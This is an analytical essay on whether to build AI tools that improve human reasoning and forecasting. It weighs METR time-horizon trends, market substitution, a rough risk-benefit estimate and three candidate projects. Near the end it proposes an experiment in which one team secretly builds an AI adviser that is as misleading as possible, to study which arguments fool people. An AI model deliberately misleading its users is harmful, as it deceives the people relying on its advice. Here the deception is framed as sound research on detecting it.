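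Of AI's two kinds of ability, building has advanced faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and warns that it may not have sped up as much in other work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

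This is good evidence that building can advance separately, but weaker evidence that understanding can. Developers pulled building ahead by training models on problems with checkable answers, and nobody has an equally powerful method for geopolitics or ethics. One of Finnveden's main candidates is "scalable oversight", ways for people to check AI work that is too complex to check directly. For example, a system might break a long argument into small steps so that a person can check a few of them. He expects this to help most where feedback is poor. He also imagines an AI system trained to predict share prices, which might develop powerful ideas about how the world works while its developers saw only the prices. Methods for drawing out those ideas would add to human understanding without making the system more capable.

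The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to aim for understanding from the start. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he described "Scientist AI", an approach that would train systems to work out what is true and be honest about their uncertainty rather than to please people. If this approach produced strong systems, that would be better evidence for Finnveden's view than any so far.

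### Two tests for durable work

Finnveden expects a lot of work on AI reasoning to stop mattering within a couple of years, so he suggests two tests for choosing projects.

Whether extra effort would change the outcome depends partly on whether more computing power will solve the problem by default. AI researchers have often built human knowledge into their systems and then seen general methods with more computing power do better, a pattern they call the "bitter lesson". A forecasting system that always starts by looking up how often similar events have happened may do better today because of that fixed step, but a later model will look this up when it is useful without being programmed to. By contrast, software that writes thousands of forecasting questions and later scores the answers becomes more useful as computing gets cheaper, because developers can train models on everything it produces.

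The other test is whether industry already funds the work. AI companies have huge incentives to build agents that can work alone for long periods, so a small charity working on the same problem would add almost nothing.

Work that fails these tests can still be useful. People who build a short-lived tool gain skills they can apply to the next one, and a good demonstration might persuade a government or an AI company to invest. Finnveden is only moderately enthusiastic about demonstrations, because people may judge AI by their general impression of how clever the latest model is.

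### What the market would supply anyway

*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) gives several reasons why extra effort might change little. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity builds a tool that a company was planning to build, the company may drop its plan, leaving the world with one tool either way. Automation may later mean that the tool takes almost no effort to copy. A change in the underlying technology may also make the tool obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

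Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't think these problems are fatal. The market might take a year or two to adjust, and people could use the tool in the meantime. A charity could also pick tools that are hard to sell, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as collecting people's judgements. Qureshi says, for example, that financial traders will pay for some kinds of forecasting, but that there is much less commercial pressure to forecast other things or to build good tools for reasoning about ethics. A project that a rival overtakes might still speed up later ones by attracting investment.

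Forethought adds that money and talent are pouring into AI because there are more good opportunities than people pursuing them. That is a good reason to think gaps exist, but it is less clear that a small group can tell which gaps will remain when its tool is ready.

### What a few months are worth

If extra work mostly brings tools forward by months, its value depends on how much AI changes in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's estimate that AI "time horizons" double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Over m months it grows by a factor of

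2^(m / 3.6)

On this trend, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 over three months and 3.2 over six. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, so they would reach about 48 hours three months later and 86 hours after six. A verification tool that came six months late would face AI agents able to complete tasks about three times as long.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change would put the three-month factor between 1.7 and 1.9.

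The factor is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with 1.8 times the time horizon isn't 1.8 times as dangerous or 1.8 times as good at giving advice.

Ordinary work may also be changing more slowly than METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than the projections. If time horizons at work doubled only once a year, they would grow by a factor of about 1.2 in three months.

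Fast progress makes a three-month lead more valuable while it lasts. But if a clever design only makes today's model as good as the one due in three months, the lead will be gone when that model arrives.

### How automated research shifts the limits

AI is also starting to change how quickly people can build the tools themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at one leading company. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

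In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in April 2026, Forethought argues that once AI can do the work of developing these tools, the main limits on them will become computing power, adoption and ground truth.

Suppose a new advisory tool needs three stages of 12 months each: development, then expert rating of its answers, then time for a ministry to learn to trust it. If AI makes development ten times faster, the total falls from 36 months to about 25. Even instant development would leave 24 months. Cutting development time by a quarter would save three months before the speedup but only nine days after it, while cutting the rating time by a quarter would still save three months.

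This is a good reason to start now on the parts that depend on people. Forethought suggests collecting judgements about what wise decisions look like, and recording researchers' internal discussions so that AI can later learn how they work. It would also like people to design "self-play loops", in which AI systems generate their own training material. There should be good reason to think these loops will lead towards the truth. Models might be able to learn a lot from a well-designed loop before they can invent one.

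A few companies and governments will decide how to use most computing power. Finnveden can imagine leading AI projects that keep improving their systems' forecasting and strategic analysis and share the results with other institutions. He can equally imagine them using AI almost entirely for technical research. He admits that both may seem possible only because of his own ignorance. If both really are possible, persuading the people who allocate computing power could matter more than building another prototype.

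### A rough estimate of the benefit

The risk model used earlier had a reasoning tool lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.1%. Extra work deserves credit for only part of that 0.9-point fall, since the tool might have come anyway. Suppose the work brings the tool forward by three months, and the decision that the tool would improve is equally likely to come at any point in a 30-month period that includes those three months. There is then a one in ten chance that the decision comes while the tool exists only because of the extra work. On average, the work lowers the risk by

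0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 percentage points

If the work also adds more than 0.09 points of risk, it does more harm than good. For example, if each month of lost preparation time adds 0.1 points of risk, bringing dangerous AI forward by 27 days would cancel the benefit. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that a tool for automated negotiation would have very little effect on when powerful AI arrives. It might add to hype and attract investment, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work.

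These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the inputs. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Fall in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| The decision comes within a 6-month period, not 30 months | 0.45 |
| The work brings the tool forward by only one week | 0.007 |
| Unforced errors cause 20% of the risk, not 60% | 0.03 |
| Decision-makers always use and trust the tool, not 30% of the time | 0.30 |
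| The tool corrects every unforced error, not half of them | 0.18 |
| The risk without the tool is 1%, not 10% | 0.009 |

Making the tool perfect only doubles the benefit. Timing matters far more, since the second and third rows differ by a factor of more than 60. Work that could be very valuable just before a major decision might have no value a year after it.

Flourishing can matter as much as any of these inputs. In the two-factor model, a 10% risk of catastrophe means that S, the chance of survival, is 0.9. If F, the quality of a surviving future, is 0.2, then lowering the risk by 0.09 percentage points adds 0.2 × 0.0009 = 0.00018 to the value of the future. Raising F by 0.02 percentage points adds the same amount (0.9 × 0.0002). If F were 0.5, it would have to rise by 0.05 percentage points to match the same reduction in risk.

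A tool for moral reflection could therefore match the whole survival benefit by making the future very slightly better, or cancel that benefit by making people's values very slightly worse. Someone's view of whether the work is worthwhile may depend mostly on a change of 0.02 points in F, which no study could detect.

### How many people should do this work

The published recommendations are judgements, not the result of a calculation like this one. In March 2025, Forethought suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk should do this work, and thought the right share could later exceed half. In an article for 80,000 Hours that September, Qureshi called for perhaps a few hundred more people and noted that Forethought was more optimistic. Qureshi rates the work "sometimes recommended" and says that many people might do more good on one of 80,000 Hours' top priorities. 80,000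 Hours lists AI-enhanced decision making among its "emerging priorities" and power-seeking AI systems among its "core problems".

The two recommendations may be closer than they look. If 1,500 people worked on existential risk, Forethought's 30% would be 450 people, which is also a few hundred. That share covers more kinds of work, though, including AI that automates safety research and AI that helps detect new diseases. The recommendations also aren't independent. Qureshi's article draws heavily on Forethought's, and the Future of Life Foundation, which funds people to build such tools, supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the Forethought article.

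Some people would rather work on AI safety directly. Forethought replies that one person who helps to automate an important task can direct far more labour than they could do themselves. This argument is strong if the automated work is good, but much weaker in areas where nobody can tell whether it is. Someone making this choice also has to compare working on the tools with the best alternative open to them. If the same team could lower the risk by 0.15 points by testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour, a 0.09-point benefit wouldn't justify building a reasoning tool instead.

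Others would prioritize slowing AI down. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) responds to METR's assessment by pointing out that people could stop the AI companies, or the companies could choose to stop. He thinks AI improving itself this soon would probably go very badly and would likely kill everyone. On his view, extra time is worth more than any single tool because it also helps every other kind of preparation, though he doesn't compare a slowdown with reasoning tools.

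Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up good applications because anyone can do it without permission and hardly anyone will object, whereas if one company slows down, others may take its place. They have a point, but if anyone can build a tool without permission, somebody else may build it anyway. Qureshi notes that society can slow dangerous technology and speed up protective technology at the same time, although a person choosing a career usually has to pick one.

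The two approaches may also help each other. A contributor to the discussion in *Good AI epistemics as an offramp* suggests that improving AI's strategic competence makes most sense for people who are fairly confident that AI systems near human level will be aligned but worry about what happens next. Trustworthy AI advisers might help people agree to slow down. Someone who doesn't expect those systems to be trustworthy has more reason to work on safety first.

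The expected date of very powerful AI affects the choice in two opposite ways. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI would probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. If they are right, every month matters more, but a ministry would have hardly any time to learn to trust a new tool. Finnveden's advice to start some of these projects inside AI companies, which have the strongest models and will make many of the most important decisions, looks better on this schedule.

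### Three projects

Building a general forecasting system does badly on both of Finnveden's tests. Alexander reports that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so general AI progress soon erases most of a specialised system's lead. Start-ups also already sell forecasting systems.

Better ways of testing long-range forecasts look more durable. If a model had learned only from material written before 2010, researchers could ask it about 2020 and check its answers immediately. Developers could produce such models by training on material in date order, but they would have to commit to this before an expensive training run begins. Someone would also need to date the material, which is hard because people edit old web pages, and more computing power alone won't fix wrong dates.

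Forecasting AI progress is another gap. Alexander thinks it is much easier to persuade AI safety workers than politicians to take forecasts seriously. A system that was good only at forecasting AI progress could therefore soon influence AI safety grants and policy work, even if no government used it.

The case for a fact-checking tool depends on where people would use it. More computing power will probably make AI better at finding evidence, but won't by itself make people with different politics trust the result. X already pays for this work, and its own system writes about half of all visible notes. The note writer that Young helped build came earlier and may have led X to build its system sooner, or X may have been about to build one anyway. Another note writer for X would now add little. Checking X's notes independently, or tracing claims across websites that no single company controls,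 would probably add more.

Training data for philosophical reasoning comes closest to passing both tests, but it doesn't clearly pass them. Expert ratings take human time that more computing power can't replace. Philanthropists also seem more willing than companies to pay for philosophy of this kind. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reports that the foundation Good Ventures gave the London School of Economics $5.3 million for a research group that will work mainly on the challenges of transformative AI. That money pays philosophers to do research, not to rate arguments for AI training, so the ratings may still lack funding.

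However, a collection of expert ratings is the kind of human knowledge that researchers should avoid relying on, according to the bitter lesson. If general progress soon brings models close to the ceiling on the rated critiques, as the people who built that test loosely expected, collecting thousands more ratings will have made little difference.

Finnveden's proposed experiments might produce longer-lasting data. One team would make an AI adviser as helpful as possible on questions that events will settle within a year, while another team would secretly make one as misleading as possible. Researchers would then see which arguments helped people reach the truth and which fooled them. If people couldn't spot the misleading adviser on these questions, they would have little reason to trust their own judgement of AI advice on philosophy.
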